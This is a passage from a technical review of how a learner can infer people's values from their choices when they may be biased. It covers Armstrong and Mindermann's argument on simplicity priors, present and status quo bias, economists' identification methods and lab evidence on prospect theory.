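| Indifferent planner, zero reward | 0 | 0 | Keeps the account whatever the rewards are | Either |
| Greedy planner, reward for whatever the customer does | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher immediate reward | Keep |
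| Anti-greedy planner, the same reward negated | −1 | 0 | Takes the lower immediate reward | Switch |

All four predict that the customer keeps the account. The indifferent planner keeps it by definition. The greedy planner keeps it because 1 is greater than 0, and the anti-greedy planner keeps it because −1 is less than 0.

These explanations differ in what they imply about mistakes. With the indifferent planner, nothing matters to the customer, so nothing can be a mistake. With the greedy planner, the customer values only doing what they do, so they never make a mistake. With the anti-greedy planner, everything the customer does is a mistake, and a helpful assistant would reverse all of it. This last explanation gives the same advice about the bank account as status quo bias does, but only by coincidence.

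### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

These three explanations look contrived, which is the obvious reason to reject them. But Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that preferring simple explanations, known as Occam's razor, does not solve the learner's problem, although it does help scientists choose among the infinitely many curves that pass through any set of points. They measure an object's complexity $K$ by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

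The argument has two steps, and they have tried to prove only one of them. That step is that the degenerate pairs are about as simple as any compatible pair can be. Take the simplest compatible pair, whatever it is. Running its planner on its reward function produces the policy. Given the policy, a few more lines of code turn it into the indifferent planner ("return this policy") or into the greedy planner's reward ("1 for what this policy does, 0 otherwise"). Each degenerate pair is therefore longer than the simplest pair by at most a small constant $c$:

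$$K(\text{degenerate pair}) \le K(\text{simplest compatible pair}) + c$$

The same reasoning applies to reversed values. The negative of a planner $D$ is the planner $-D$ that satisfies $(-D)(r) = D(-r)$. Then $(-D)(-r) = D(r) = \pi$, so reversing both the planner and the reward function leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds about two minus signs to the description. In the bank example, this turns the customer who would gain 0.3 by switching into one who would lose 0.3, so the right advice changes from switching to keeping.

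The other step is that the explanation people would consider reasonable is much longer than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a conjecture and support it informally. They point to an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable explanation of such a person's behaviour has to include how strong this effect is, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. When Slovic and Tversky asked people in 1974 about the Allais paradox, a puzzle about risky choices, they got different answers about which choice was rational, and some people changed their minds after hearing an argument. A reasonable explanation has to include answers to all such questions, and the behaviour does not determine them.

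If the conjecture is right, a simplicity prior does harm by favouring degenerate explanations. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of length, so an explanation 20 bits longer than a degenerate one would initially be about a million times less likely. Because both predict the person's behaviour perfectly, no observation of that behaviour would change the ratio.

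This argument depends on the programming language used to measure complexity. One could design a language in which the reasonable explanation has the one-character program "0" and every other explanation needs an extremely long program. An object's complexity in two languages differs by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to languages in which the few operations they use, such as picking the option with the highest reward, have short programs. Ordinary languages seem to qualify, since picking the highest reward takes a loop and a comparison. A language that made the reasonable explanation short would have human judgements about bias built in, so choosing it would be another way of making assumptions about bias.

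Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help either. One proposal is to count running time as well as length, but the indifferent planner runs as fast as the policy. Another is to require the planner and reward function to be about equally complex. That excludes the three pairs in the table, but a pair whose planner is indifferent in some situations and greedy in the rest can still meet the requirement.

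### Why more tasks need not help

In the usual theory of inverse reinforcement learning, a learner that sees an optimal demonstrator act in enough different environments can recover the reward function, apart from its scale and a constant that does not affect choices. This no longer holds when the demonstrator's rationality is unknown. Going from ten tasks to a thousand only makes the policy longer, and the indifferent planner returns the longer policy just as well. Requiring the same planner in every task does not help either, because reversing the planner and the rewards in all the tasks at once leaves the behaviour unchanged.

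Adding more people has a similar limit. *BA-DPO* (2026), a paper on training language models directly on human comparisons, splits each rater's bias into a part shared by all raters and a personal deviation. Suppose three raters overvalue confident answers by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The shared part is 0.4, and the deviations are −0.2, 0 and 0.2. The paper proves that the model's implicit reward can absorb the shared part because that part, like any reward, depends only on the prompt and the answer. The implicit reward cannot absorb the deviations because the model never observes which rater made a comparison. A reward function that includes a 0.4 bonus for confidence is therefore consistent with the training data.

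*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) notes that the literature on preference-based training often treats systematic rater bias as a data quality problem to be fixed with better auditing and data collection. Auditing can work if the auditor checks the answers against something other than the raters' own choices.

### Which parts of the result carry weight

The first theorem is close to trivial, and Armstrong and Mindermann say the same of its proof. It shows that a learner can infer nothing if it allows every conceivable planner, which nobody proposes to do. The regret bound is a worst case over all reward functions, including absurd ones. One referee thought this part had little novelty, given the result by Everitt and colleagues, and advised Armstrong and Mindermann to emphasise simplicity instead. NeurIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, published the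 referees' reports alongside it.

That part is newer but less secure. The same referee objected that the draft simply assumed that information about biases is complex even for someone who already knows the policy. The constant $c$ might also be large, in which case being within $c$ of the simplest explanation would mean little. Armstrong and Mindermann's reply persuaded the referee to raise the paper's score, but the claim about reasonable explanations is still a conjecture.

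A critic disputed that conjecture in 2019, arguing that a very complex explanation can still be the shortest one for human behaviour, which is itself very complex. If people really do have values and a flawed procedure for acting on them, the shortest program for their behaviour might contain both. The degenerate pairs are built from the policy, so they would then contain this program plus a few extra lines, and a search for the simplest explanation would find the reasonable one first. The critic added that the same argument would rule out using simplicity to find physical laws, since one could explain the history of the universe by an empty starting state and a "law" that lists everything that happens. Physicists nevertheless trust simplicity to find better laws than that.

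Armstrong's later post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* explains why he thinks physics is different. No observation could distinguish general relativity from a theory in which invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts, but this does no harm because both theories give the same predictions. Two accounts of someone's preferences can also give the same predictions, yet a machine will do very different things depending on which one it acts on. A commenter on the post gives the example of heroin. People who tried it would go on to behave as if they wanted it, so a machine could infer that everybody wants heroin and that not having tried it is a mistake.

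The comparison with physics is closer than the example of the angels suggests. Physicists also want to know what would have happened under other conditions, and two theories that agree about everything that did happen can disagree about that. The dispute comes down to whether the brain contains anything like a separate set of values, so that the shortest description of behaviour would have to include it. Christiano describes human decisions as the product of many interacting processes that evolved to serve reproduction, which makes this doubtful. The critic also suspected that simplicity would be insufficient, but for different reasons from those in the paper.

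*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) restates the result as an inequality in which the planner and reward together contain more information than the policy. The inequality holds because the pair determines the policy but can't be recovered from it. It also holds for the degenerate pairs, so it doesn't show that the reasonable explanation is longer than the degenerate ones.

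The argument from reversing both the planner and the reward best withstands this criticism. Even if the critic is right that the reasonable explanation is the shortest, the reversed one is only a few symbols longer. If those symbols come to four bits, a simplicity prior favours the person's real values over their exact opposites by 16 to 1. A lifetime of observation would not change this, because both explanations predict the same behaviour. Odds of 16 to 1 are uncomfortably low for a system that will act on the answer.

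### How much has to be assumed

People can still work out what their friends want. Armstrong and Mindermann take that as evidence that humans share normative assumptions, which they do not get from observation alone. Gorman and Armstrong's examples include the assumptions that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, that this is not a good thing, and that moral values count for more than tastes. They compare such assumptions to labelled examples in machine learning, where a system can use a few labels to make sense of a large amount of unlabelled data. They think the full list would be too complex to write out by hand, so developers would have to try some assumptions, see what the system does and revise them.

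In many applications a short list may be enough. Christiano accepted that simple error models work in narrow domains such as driving somewhere, where people behave more or less rationally, but doubted that they would work for designing a city or running a company. Another NeurIPS referee argued that existing methods perform closely enough, even though they do not guarantee finding the true reward function. *Supervised Reward Inference* instead describes learning how people turn rewards into behaviour from cases where the rewards are already known. Shah and colleagues also tried this, as well as the weaker assumption that people are close to rational.

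The strength of the assumptions needed depends on the error. Assuming that people get what they want more often than they would by chance is enough to rule out the anti-greedy planner. It does not settle whether a pull of 0.4 towards an existing bank account is a value or a bias, because people with such a pull still do much better than chance. To settle that, the learner needs an assumption specifically about status quo bias. Present bias needs a separate assumption.

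One could also look for evidence inside the decision-maker, as Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate with a game of poker. Alice has a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money and think her cards are better. Or she may be in love with him, want him to win, and have concluded from his confident play that he has the one hand that beats hers. Her action is the same in both cases. But if Alice were a computer program, one could check whether the program estimates its chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. This works only if one knows what the program's variables stand for, and nobody has identified the corresponding variables in a human brain.

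### What stays hidden when the planner is known

Suppose the learner somehow knows the planner exactly. Several reward functions can still produce the same behaviour, a milder problem that theorists call partial identifiability. For a noisily rational person who discounts the future at a constant rate, it is harmless as long as the environment stays the same. Such a person's choices depend only on how the options in a given state compare. The learner therefore can't detect an amount $\Phi(s)$ that shifts the value of all the options in state $s$ equally:

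$$Q_2(s,a) = Q_1(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

A shift like this, known as potential shaping, never changes which option is best.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) shows that preferences are even harder to infer from behaviour when people's discounting makes them reverse their plans. In its example, buying a gym membership has a reward of $-1$, exercising $-16$, and enjoying the results afterwards $30$. The person discounts hyperbolically, dividing a reward $t$ steps away by $1 + t$. Before buying, the whole plan is worth $-1 - 16/2 + 30/3 = 1$, which is better than going home for $0$. Once the person has the membership, exercising is worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$, which is worse than going home. Someone who sticks to the original plan buys the membership and exercises. A naive person buys it and then goes home,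 and a sophisticated person never buys it because they foresee that they wouldn't exercise.

A second person, with rewards invented here to produce the same behaviour as the naive person's, enjoys owning a membership (worth 1), mildly dislikes exercise (−1) and gets nothing from the results (0). For this person too, buying is worth 1 more than going home, and exercising is worth 1 less. If choices are noisy with $\beta = 1$, both people buy 73% of the time, and both exercise 27% of the time when they have a membership. Even a learner that knows exactly how they discount cannot tell them apart.

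An assistant designed to correct their present bias would need to tell the two people apart. Without discounting, the first person gains $-1 - 16 + 30 = 13$ from buying a membership and exercising, so the assistant should get them to the gym. The second gains 1 from buying a membership and going home, but 0 if they also exercise, so the assistant should not intervene.

Skalse and Abate prove that the gym example generalises. In almost every environment where episodes end, and for almost any mismatch in discounting, each reward function has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour but has a different best policy under constant discounting. They don't cover prospect theory or other biases, or settle what happens if the learner gets the discounting wrong. Their result makes the long-run standard that O'Donoghue and Rabin favour for judging present-biased choices hard to apply even where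 everyone accepts it, because behaviour in one environment may not reveal the person's long-run interests.

New tasks are informative here, unlike when the planner is unknown. If offered the results of exercise without the effort, the first person would eagerly accept and the second would not care. Economists have worked out which kinds of additional data restore identification in cases like this.

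### When sensible behaviour looks like a bias

A learner can mistake a human error for a value. If it has a list of human biases, it can also make the opposite mistake and correct behaviour that was never an error.

Confirmation bias is a good example. *From Observation to Intervention* treats it as well documented that people learn more from good news about their choices than from bad news. Much of the evidence comes from a simple game. A player repeatedly chooses between two options that pay out with unknown probabilities, and in some versions also sees what the other option would have paid. Researchers then fit a model in which the player's estimate $Q$ of an option moves by a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of each surprise:

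$$Q_{\text{new}} = Q + \alpha\,(\text{payout} - Q)$$

Researchers let the learning rate $\alpha$ differ between good and bad news. They diagnose confirmation bias if $\alpha$ is higher for good news about the chosen option and bad news about the rejected one.

Godara (2025), in *Bias or Optimality*, applied this procedure to unbiased simulated players, who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and the fit indicated confirmation bias for them too. For these players the correct fraction is $1/(t+3)$ after $t$ observations, the same for good and bad news. It falls from a third at the start to about 4% after 20 observations, since one more payout matters less to someone who has seen many, so the players soon stop switching between the options. A model with a fixed fraction keeps reacting to every payout and would switch too often. It can reproduce the players' steadiness only by exaggerating the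 difference between the options, which it does by giving more weight to news that favours the current choice.

This does not show that real people are unbiased. The model with confirmation bias fitted human players' choices more closely than the Bayesian model did. The Bayesian model had a slightly better average score (22.1 against 23.3, where lower is better) only because the score penalises extra parameters and the Bayesian model has fewer. Godara suggests that a mixture of shrinking updates and real bias may describe people best. He also proposes a test in which the experimenter ends the game by offering a third option, whose payout lies between the two models' estimates of what the player expects from one of the old options, and sees which the player takes.

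Chen (2026), in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, makes a similar point about attitudes to risk. The agent maximises expected total reward and has no special dislike of losses, but it is ruined for good if its wealth reaches zero. In one version, it can take a certain gain of 1 or a gamble that wins 24 with probability 0.65 and otherwise loses 30. The gamble is worth 5.1 on average, but when the agent's wealth is 30 or less, a single loss would ruin it, so the best policy is to take the certain 1. In another version, wealth is shrinking, and the agent can accept a certain loss of 16 or take a gamble that loses 18 on average but has a 40% chance of winning 30. Close to ruin, the best policy is to gamble, because the safe option only delays ruin. An observer who looked at one decision at a time would see an agent that avoids risk when winning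 and seeks it when losing, as prospect theory describes.

Chen also computes a counterpart of loss aversion, the amount by which a loss lowers the agent's prospects divided by the amount by which a win raises them. When the agent is far from ruin, wins and losses are equal in size, and the chance of winning is 65%, this ratio is 2.14, close to Tversky and Kahneman's estimate of 2.25 for people. The match means little, because the ratio is 1.55 when the chance of winning is 55% and 4.34 when it is 80%. Chen does not argue that human loss aversion is optimal, and the model does not cover framing or the weighting of small probabilities. It also does not explain why students turn down a favourable coin flip for $10, since they are not facing ruin.

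A tenant with one month's rent in savings who refuses a good bet may be making no mistake, and an assistant that corrected them for loss aversion would be advising them to risk their home. To tell the tenant from the student, the assistant would have to know what each stands to lose, which can't be learned from the choice alone.

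## Theory: what further data can separate them

Economists faced this problem before computer scientists. They wanted to predict how people would respond to untried policies, such as a new tax, and past behaviour alone was a poor guide. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields and show that they reached nearly the same model. In the economists' version, called dynamic discrete choice, people always take the best option, but the observer cannot see everything that matters to them on a given day, so their choices look random. Under the usual assumptions, this leads to the noisy-rationality formula.

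### Three unknowns behind every choice

In this model, a person's policy $\pi$ depends on their reward function $r$, their discount factor $\delta$, which measures patience, and their beliefs $p$ about what each action leads to:

$$\pi = f(\delta, r, p)$$

John Rust in 1994, and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar in 2002, were among those who showed that an observer cannot infer a person's rewards, beliefs and discount factor from their choices alone. The choices reveal only how the options in each state compare. With ten states and two actions, the policy consists of ten probabilities, while the unknowns are 20 rewards, 180 probabilities describing the person's beliefs, and the discount factor.

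Economists therefore settle most of the unknowns by assumption. They often assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the real probabilities, which the economist can estimate from data. They also tend to set the discount factor in advance and to treat the reward of one "anchor" action in each state as known. That leaves ten unknown rewards, which can be calculated from the ten observed probabilities. But Rawat and Rust warn that if the anchor's assumed reward is wrong, the model will still fit past behaviour perfectly but may mispredict what people do when circumstances change.

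Assuming rational expectations can mislead in the same way, because a model that rules out false beliefs has to attribute the student's missed deadline to their values.

Where the goal is obvious, the observer can fix the reward instead and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust use the example of professional tennis players, who presumably want to win the game they are serving. If the observer sets the reward to 1 for winning and 0 for losing, and restricts the form the beliefs can take, they can infer from the direction of the serves how players think each direction affects their chances. The observer could then find mistakes by comparing those beliefs with the real odds. This relies on the normative assumption that only winning matters, which is reasonable in tennis but not in most of life.

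### Exclusion restrictions

Another way to separate two unknowns is to find something that changes only one of them. The assumption that it doesn't affect the other is called an exclusion restriction. Heffetz, O'Donoghue and Schneider (2023), in *A Note on the Identification of Present Bias and Forgetting*, give an example from their research on parking tickets in New York, where the timing of reminder letters varied. A letter does not change the fine or the effort of paying it, so if it makes people pay, they had probably forgotten.

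The earlier phone contract example shows how such a restriction can help. The learner could find only the sum of the value of staying (1.0 on average) and the status quo bias (0.4). Suppose the phone company picks some customers at random and makes them choose a contract with nothing preselected. If this removes the bias and changes nothing else, their readings will average 1.0, and the difference between the two groups' averages will be the bias. With 1,000 customers in each group, this estimate of the bias would typically be off by about 0.05.

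The weak point is the assumption that requiring customers to choose "changes nothing else". Part of the real value of staying is that it saves trouble. If the company also fills in the forms for customers who have to choose, it removes some of that value along with the bias, and the learner will count the saved trouble as an error. Nobody could detect this from the readings without knowing about the forms.

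### Why last-minute behaviour does not reveal present bias

Heidhues and Strack (2021) prove in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices* that the timing of people's choices alone cannot establish that they are present-biased. Researchers have used delays, such as leaving a chore until the deadline, as evidence of present bias.

In their model, a person has until day $T$ to do a task. How burdensome or pleasant the task is varies randomly from day to day, always with the same distribution $F$, and the person sees how it is that day before deciding whether to do it. Even a patient person has a reason to wait, since the task may be easier tomorrow. The observer knows the exact chance $q_t$ that the person does the task on day $t$ if it is still undone, but does not see how burdensome or pleasant it is on any day.

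The chance $q_t$ never falls as the deadline approaches, whether or not the person is present-biased, because fewer chances of an easy day remain. Heidhues and Strack's main result is the converse. Take any chances that never fall,

$$0 < q_1 \le q_2 \le \dots \le q_T < 1,$$

and choose almost any patience $\delta$ and present bias $\beta_{\text{now}}$. Some distribution $F$ will make a person with that $\delta$ and $\beta_{\text{now}}$ behave in exactly this way. The result covers people who fully foresee their present bias and people who don't foresee it at all.

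In an invented example, a person has two days to do a task, missing the deadline leads to a fee of 10 on the third day, and $\delta$ is 1. For a patient person, the task costs 0 on an easy day (20% of days), 8 on a middling day (30%) and 12 on a bad day (50%). On day two, this person does the task unless the day is bad, because 12 is more than the fee. On day one, waiting costs $0.3 \times 8 + 0.5 \times 10 = 7.4$ on average, so they do the task only if the day is easy.

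A second person has a $\beta_{\text{now}}$ of 0.5, and a middling day costs them only 4. On day two the fee feels like 5, so they also do the task unless the day is bad. On day one, waiting costs 6.2 on average but feels like 3.1, so they also do the task only if the day is easy. Both people have a 20% chance of doing the task on day one and a 50% chance on day two.

An assistant should treat the two people differently, though. If day one is middling, the patient person is right to wait, because doing the task now would cost 8 and waiting costs 7.4. For the other person, doing it now would cost 4 and waiting costs 6.2 on average, so their delay is a mistake by the long-run standard.

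Heidhues and Strack's general construction resembles this example. For a person who foresees their bias, they place the possible costs at the points where the person is indifferent between acting and waiting. The probability of each cost is the rise in the chance of acting from one day to the next, like the 30% for middling days (50% minus 20%). The costs then follow from a set of linear equations. For a person who doesn't foresee the bias, they start with a list of cut-offs, build a distribution that gives the right chances of acting, and compute the cut-offs it would produce. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that, for some starting list, the computed cut-offs equal the original ones.

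In practice, researchers assume a shape for $F$, and that assumption determines the answer. Heidhues and Strack simulated a person with no present bias whose payoffs followed a uniform distribution over five days. They gave the observer the exact chances, the right $\delta$, and the true mean and variance of the payoffs. An observer who assumed a normal distribution estimated $\beta_{\text{now}}$ at 0.82. One who assumed an extreme-value distribution, the shape behind the noisy-rationality formula, estimated it at about 0.57. The normal distribution fitted so well that the observer would have had no sign of the mistake. In a variant where the true $\beta_{\text{now}}$ was 0.9, observing more days eventually moved the estimates further from the truth.

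### More deadlines, prices and commitment

Many tasks have several deadlines, which might help. New York, for example, adds another penalty to a parking ticket each time the recipient misses a deadline. The chance that the recipient pays rises before each deadline and drops after it, so Heidhues and Strack's proof does not carry over directly.

Heffetz and colleagues tested this hope with numerical examples, and it mostly failed. In one example, the deadlines fall on days 20, 40 and 60, and missing each one costs 20. For an unbiased person, the effort of paying is zero on 1% of days and otherwise spreads evenly up to about 1,500. A person with a $\beta_{\text{now}}$ of 0.8 behaves almost identically if their effort has otherwise the same distribution but only goes up to about 1,100. The same happened with unequal penalties, and with two or four deadlines. These examples are not a proof, and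 with this effort distribution, enough data could in principle distinguish the two people. But Heffetz and colleagues judge the differences too small to detect in practice.

Deadlines fail as an exclusion restriction because an approaching deadline also changes how much the person gains by waiting for an easier day. Heffetz and colleagues suggest looking for data in which effort and money vary independently. Effort is immediate and a fine comes later, so present-biased people should react more strongly to effort. In the two-day example, the patient person would put in one more unit of effort to avoid one more unit of fee, while the present-biased person would do so only to avoid two. But effort is hard to observe, and the comparison requires measuring it on the same scale as money.

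Prices can help too. Heidhues and Strack consider asking people each day how much they would pay to have someone else do the task. If people delay because they hope for an easier day, the value of waiting should drop quickly as the deadline approaches, since few chances for one are left. If they delay because of present bias, it should drop more slowly. In a simulated example with a true $\beta_{\text{now}}$ of 1, five days of answers only narrowed it to between 0.82 and 1.28. Twenty days determined it closely, but only for an observer who already knew $\delta$.

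Wanting commitment is more direct evidence of time inconsistency. Under the beta-delta model, as Heidhues and Strack note, someone who pays to remove options from their future self, or to face a fine for certain actions, must be time-inconsistent. Not wanting commitment is much weaker evidence of time consistency. Naive people see no need for it. In Heidhues and Strack's model, even people who foresee their present bias would refuse an earlier deadline, because the task might be easier on one of the extra days. An earlier deadline can be attractive when a task's benefits start as soon as it is done, but calculations by the economist David Laibson suggest that people would pay little for it.

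An assistant could offer people cheap commitments instead of waiting for them to buy one. In the gym example, the naive person and the person who just liked owning a membership behaved identically. Suppose the gym offers both of them a slightly cheaper membership that obliges them to exercise. The naive person should accept, because they expect to exercise anyway, but the other would refuse, because the obligation would bother them more than the discount is worth to them.

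None of these data determine which of a person's conflicting choices the assistant should follow. If someone signs up for an obligation in January and tries to get out of it in February, calling the second choice the mistake requires the normative assumption that the long-run view is right.

### Ranking options only by choices worth trusting

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, avoid hidden values altogether and define what is better for a person in terms of choices. They describe a choice situation as a pair $(X, d)$, where $X$ is the set of options. The ancillary condition $d$ is anything that may influence the choice but should not influence a judgement of which option is better, such as which option is the default or when the person decides. If $C(X,d)$ is what the person would choose and $G$ is the set of situations that the analyst trusts, then

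$$x \, P^* \, y \quad \text{means that} \quad y \notin C(X,d) \text{ for every } (X,d) \in G \text{ that offers both } x \text{ and } y.$$

$x$ is better than $y$ if the person never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available. Bernheim and Rangel prove that this ranking is never cyclic, even if the choices are. It also never contradicts a choice the person made in a trusted situation.

However, it often gives no answer. The person who planned to wait for $110 and then took $100 on the day has chosen each option over the other, so $P^*$ does not rank them. Bernheim and Rangel argue that choices cannot resolve this conflict. Distance may protect people from lapses of self-control, or people may only appreciate a reward properly when it is in front of them. Asking the person which of the two choices should count does not help, because the answer is itself a choice made at a distance.

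To get more answers, the analyst has to trust fewer situations. Bernheim and Rangel propose dropping situations in which the person misunderstood the options, and identifying these situations with evidence other than choices, such as tests of what the person knew or noticed. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the road. On this account, a mistake is a choice in a dropped situation that conflicts with the person's choices in the trusted ones.

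This standard works well for a rater who prefers a confident answer because they missed the error in it. If they change their mind once someone points out the error, the first comparison was a mistake. It works less well for present bias, because a person who takes the $100 on the day understands both options. In earlier work on addiction, Bernheim and Rangel argued that cues associated with a drug disrupt the brain's forecasts of reward, so choices made near those cues deserve less trust. Disregarding the choice of $100 would require similar evidence, or a judgement that the long view is better.

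### Learning from people who ignore the default

*Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) applies a related idea to defaults, in cases where the observer sees each person choose only once. In the paper's example, an internet company wants to use its customers' data for advertising, and 40% of customers allow it when they have to opt in, compared with 65% when they have to opt out.

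The calculation rests on four assumptions:

- Which default a customer gets has nothing to do with what they want, as when the company assigns defaults at random.
- The default does not affect which option a customer prefers.
- Customers who would choose the same under either default prefer what they choose.
- Nobody picks an option just because it is not the default.

Anyone who goes against the default then reveals a preference. The 40% who opt in want to share their data, and the 35% who opt out do not. The remaining 25% go along with whatever the default is. Among the customers whom the default does not sway, the share who want to share their data is

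$$\frac{0.40}{0.40 + 0.35} \approx 0.53$$

The share among all customers could be anywhere from 40% to 65%, depending on what the remaining 25% want. An observer could assume that this 25% resemble other customers of the same age or education. Goldin and Reck also suggest using an exclusion restriction, which involves making some people more susceptible to the default without changing what they want, for instance by having them memorise a ten-digit number first. Suppose this lowered the share who opt in from 40% to 34%, and the share who opt out from 35% to 31%. Memorising the number would then have swayed another 10% of customers, six in ten of whom would prefer to share their data. This would suggest, but not prove, that easily swayed customers are somewhat keener on sharing than the rest.

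Goldin and Reck explain how the third assumption, the normative one, can fail. Suppose people are present-biased as well as influenced by defaults, and the observer varies only the default. A present-biased person who takes the smaller, earlier payment under both defaults looks consistent, so the method counts that choice as their preference. Like pooling, the method removes only errors that vary within the data.

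Goldin and Reck list reference points among the features that an observer could vary in this way, so the method is relevant to risk. An observer could offer some people a choice between $50 for certain and a coin flip for $100. Others would receive $100 first, then choose between giving back $50 and flipping a coin to decide whether they lose the full $100. The final amounts are the same in both versions, but prospect theory predicts that many people would take the certain option in the first and the coin flip in the second. People who make the same choice in both versions reveal an attitude to risk. Whether the others are making an error depends on the second assumption. If it really hurts to give back money one has held, the two versions are not equivalent, and choosing differently in them is not an error.

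### Testing a user with forced failures

*From Observation to Intervention* examines whether an AI system can detect a user's bias from their choices, and whether intervening helps. In its model, a user repeatedly picks one of several options, and option $k$ succeeds with an unknown probability $\mu_k$. The user updates their beliefs correctly from what they perceive. They choose by Thompson sampling, which means drawing a success rate for each option from their beliefs and picking the option with the highest draw. A biased user reasons the same way but misperceives the outcomes. The system sees only which options the user picks.

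With a static bias, the misperception does not depend on what the user believes. The user perceives a real success as a success with probability $u$, and a real failure as a success with probability $v$. To this user, option $k$ appears to succeed at the rate

$$\nu_k = u\,\mu_k + v\,(1 - \mu_k)$$

The first theorem compares this user with an unbiased user who has the same initial beliefs but lives in a world where the real success rates are $\nu$. For any number of choices $n$,

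$$P_{\text{biased},\,\mu}(a_1, \dots, a_n) = P_{\text{unbiased},\,\nu}(a_1, \dots, a_n)$$

The proof shows that, at each step, both users perceive successes at the same rate, so they form the same beliefs with the same probability and choose accordingly. If $u = 0.75$ and $v = 0.15$, for example, options that really succeed 20%, 50% and 60% of the time appear to succeed 27%, 45% and 51% of the time. No method that uses only the choices can do better than guessing, and the classifiers tested in simulations were right 50% of the time. When $v$ exceeds $u$, the order of the options reverses, so the user comes to favour the option that fails most often, and a system that relies on their choices will recommend it.

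The theorem depends on the system not seeing the outcomes. In the same simulations, an observer who could see them learned to tell the two users apart, which supports checking raters' judgments against independent facts.

Confirmation bias does depend on the user's beliefs. In the model, the user always notices successes but tends to overlook failures, especially those of an option they trust. If the user expects an option to succeed with probability $\bar\mu$, the chance that they notice a failure is at most $C(1-\bar\mu)^{\rho}$, where $C$ is a positive constant and $\rho$ is greater than 1. Such a user can get stuck on a bad option forever. In one simulation, biased users lost 17 times as much as unbiased ones over 1,000 rounds.

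The system can expose this bias by making one option fail $m$ times in a row. Suppose the user's belief about the option's success rate is a beta distribution with parameters $A$ and $B$, which act roughly like counts of past successes and failures. An unbiased user's expected success rate falls to $A/(A+B+m)$, while that of a biased user who perceives every failure as a success rises to $(A+m)/(A+B+m)$. With $A = 5$ and $B = 1$, both users start at 83%. After 16 forced failures, the unbiased user expects 23% and will probably switch, while the biased user expects 95% and will probably stay.

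The second theorem says when this test is reliable. Let $\eta$ be the error rate that the system is willing to accept, and suppose that

$$C B^{\rho} \sum_{\ell=0}^{\infty} (A+B+\ell)^{-\rho} \le \frac{\eta}{6}$$

The left side is an upper limit on the chance that the biased user notices any of the forced failures. If the condition holds, there is a finite number $m_\eta$ such that after $m_\eta$ or more forced failures

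$$\lVert Q_{\text{biased}} - Q_{\text{unbiased}} \rVert_{\text{TV}} > 1 - \eta$$

Here $Q$ is the distribution of the user's next choice, and the total variation distance on the left is 1 when two distributions do not overlap. The system can then call the user biased if they pick the failing option again, and it will be wrong with probability at most $\eta$.

The condition requires a very strong bias. In the main simulation, the biased user overlooked more than 99.9% of failures. The test also worked for some weaker biases that the theorem does not cover, but the two kinds of user became harder to distinguish as the bias weakened. The system must also know how confident the user was beforehand. Someone with 500 past successes and 100 failures would still expect a success rate of 81% after 16 more failures, and would be right to stay.

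Nobody has shown whether a system could detect confirmation bias just by watching the user, since the first theorem covers only static bias. It is also unclear which interventions would reliably expose a static bias with $v$ above zero. If $v$ is zero, the paper proves that forced failures reveal nothing, because the user perceives failures correctly and only misses successes. Forced successes seem the natural test for such a user.

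The test is hard on users. In simulations, it needed 16 rounds when the system also dictated the user's choices, and 27 when the user chose freely and the system only spoiled the option under test. Both are far below the 260 rounds that the theorem guarantees are enough, but 16 failures in a row would drive most people away. Unbiased users also face about 16 forced failures in the first version and 10 in the second. The paper concludes that systems should never fabricate outcomes, and that such tests belong in low-stakes settings with people who have agreed to them. It also points out that detecting a bias does not correct it. The normative assumption is mild, since few people would deny that they are better off seeing outcomes as they are.

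### Data for the three recurring biases

For each of the three biases, some feasible data would help, but every case still requires an assumption that the data cannot supply.

| Bias | Data that would separate error from value | Assumption still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Present bias | Choices between the same options made both in advance and on the day; effort and money costs that vary independently; responses to offers of commitment | The choice made in advance is the better guide, and the person's circumstances and tastes have not changed since |
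| Status quo bias | Choices between the same options under randomly assigned defaults, or with no default, while the trouble of switching stays the same | The default has no value in itself, and people who ignore it choose what they prefer; to cover everyone, also that people who follow it want what similar people want |
| Inconsistent risk attitudes | Choices between the same final amounts, described as gains to some people and as losses to others, with stated probabilities and a record of what each person can afford to lose | The description does not change how much an outcome matters to the person, so a loss does not really hurt more than missing an equal gain |

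## Laboratory experiments: which errors people share, and across which tasks

A pooled prior is most wrong when many people make the same mistake and make it across tasks. A mistake can meet only one of these conditions: one person may make it on every task without anyone else making it, or a whole population may make it on only one kind of question. The three recurring biases differ in how many people share them and in how many tasks they affect.

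### Risky choices in 19 countries

There is strong evidence that people are inconsistent about risk in the same ways. In 1979, Kahneman and Tversky asked students and faculty in Israel, Sweden and the United States to choose between gambles, with 64 to 141 people answering each question. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020) put 17 of their 20 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries, changing only the amounts of money. A question counted as replicated if people leaned the same way as in 1979 and the lean was statistically significant. With all countries pooled, 94% of the questions replicated.

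The results replicated for between 69% and 94% of the questions, depending on the country. Replication varied far more by question. Some questions replicated in every country, while one replicated in only 15% of them. So the options people chose between affected replication more than the country they lived in.

Most of prospect theory's claims concern pairs of questions, such as whether people who avoid a gamble in one question accept an equivalent gamble in another. In the pooled data, 12 of the 13 pairs showed the predicted shift. The other pair tested the reflection effect, in which people avoid risk when they choose between gains and seek it when they choose between losses. People split almost evenly on both of its questions, so there was no clear preference to reverse. About three-quarters of all the effects were smaller than in the original 1979 study.

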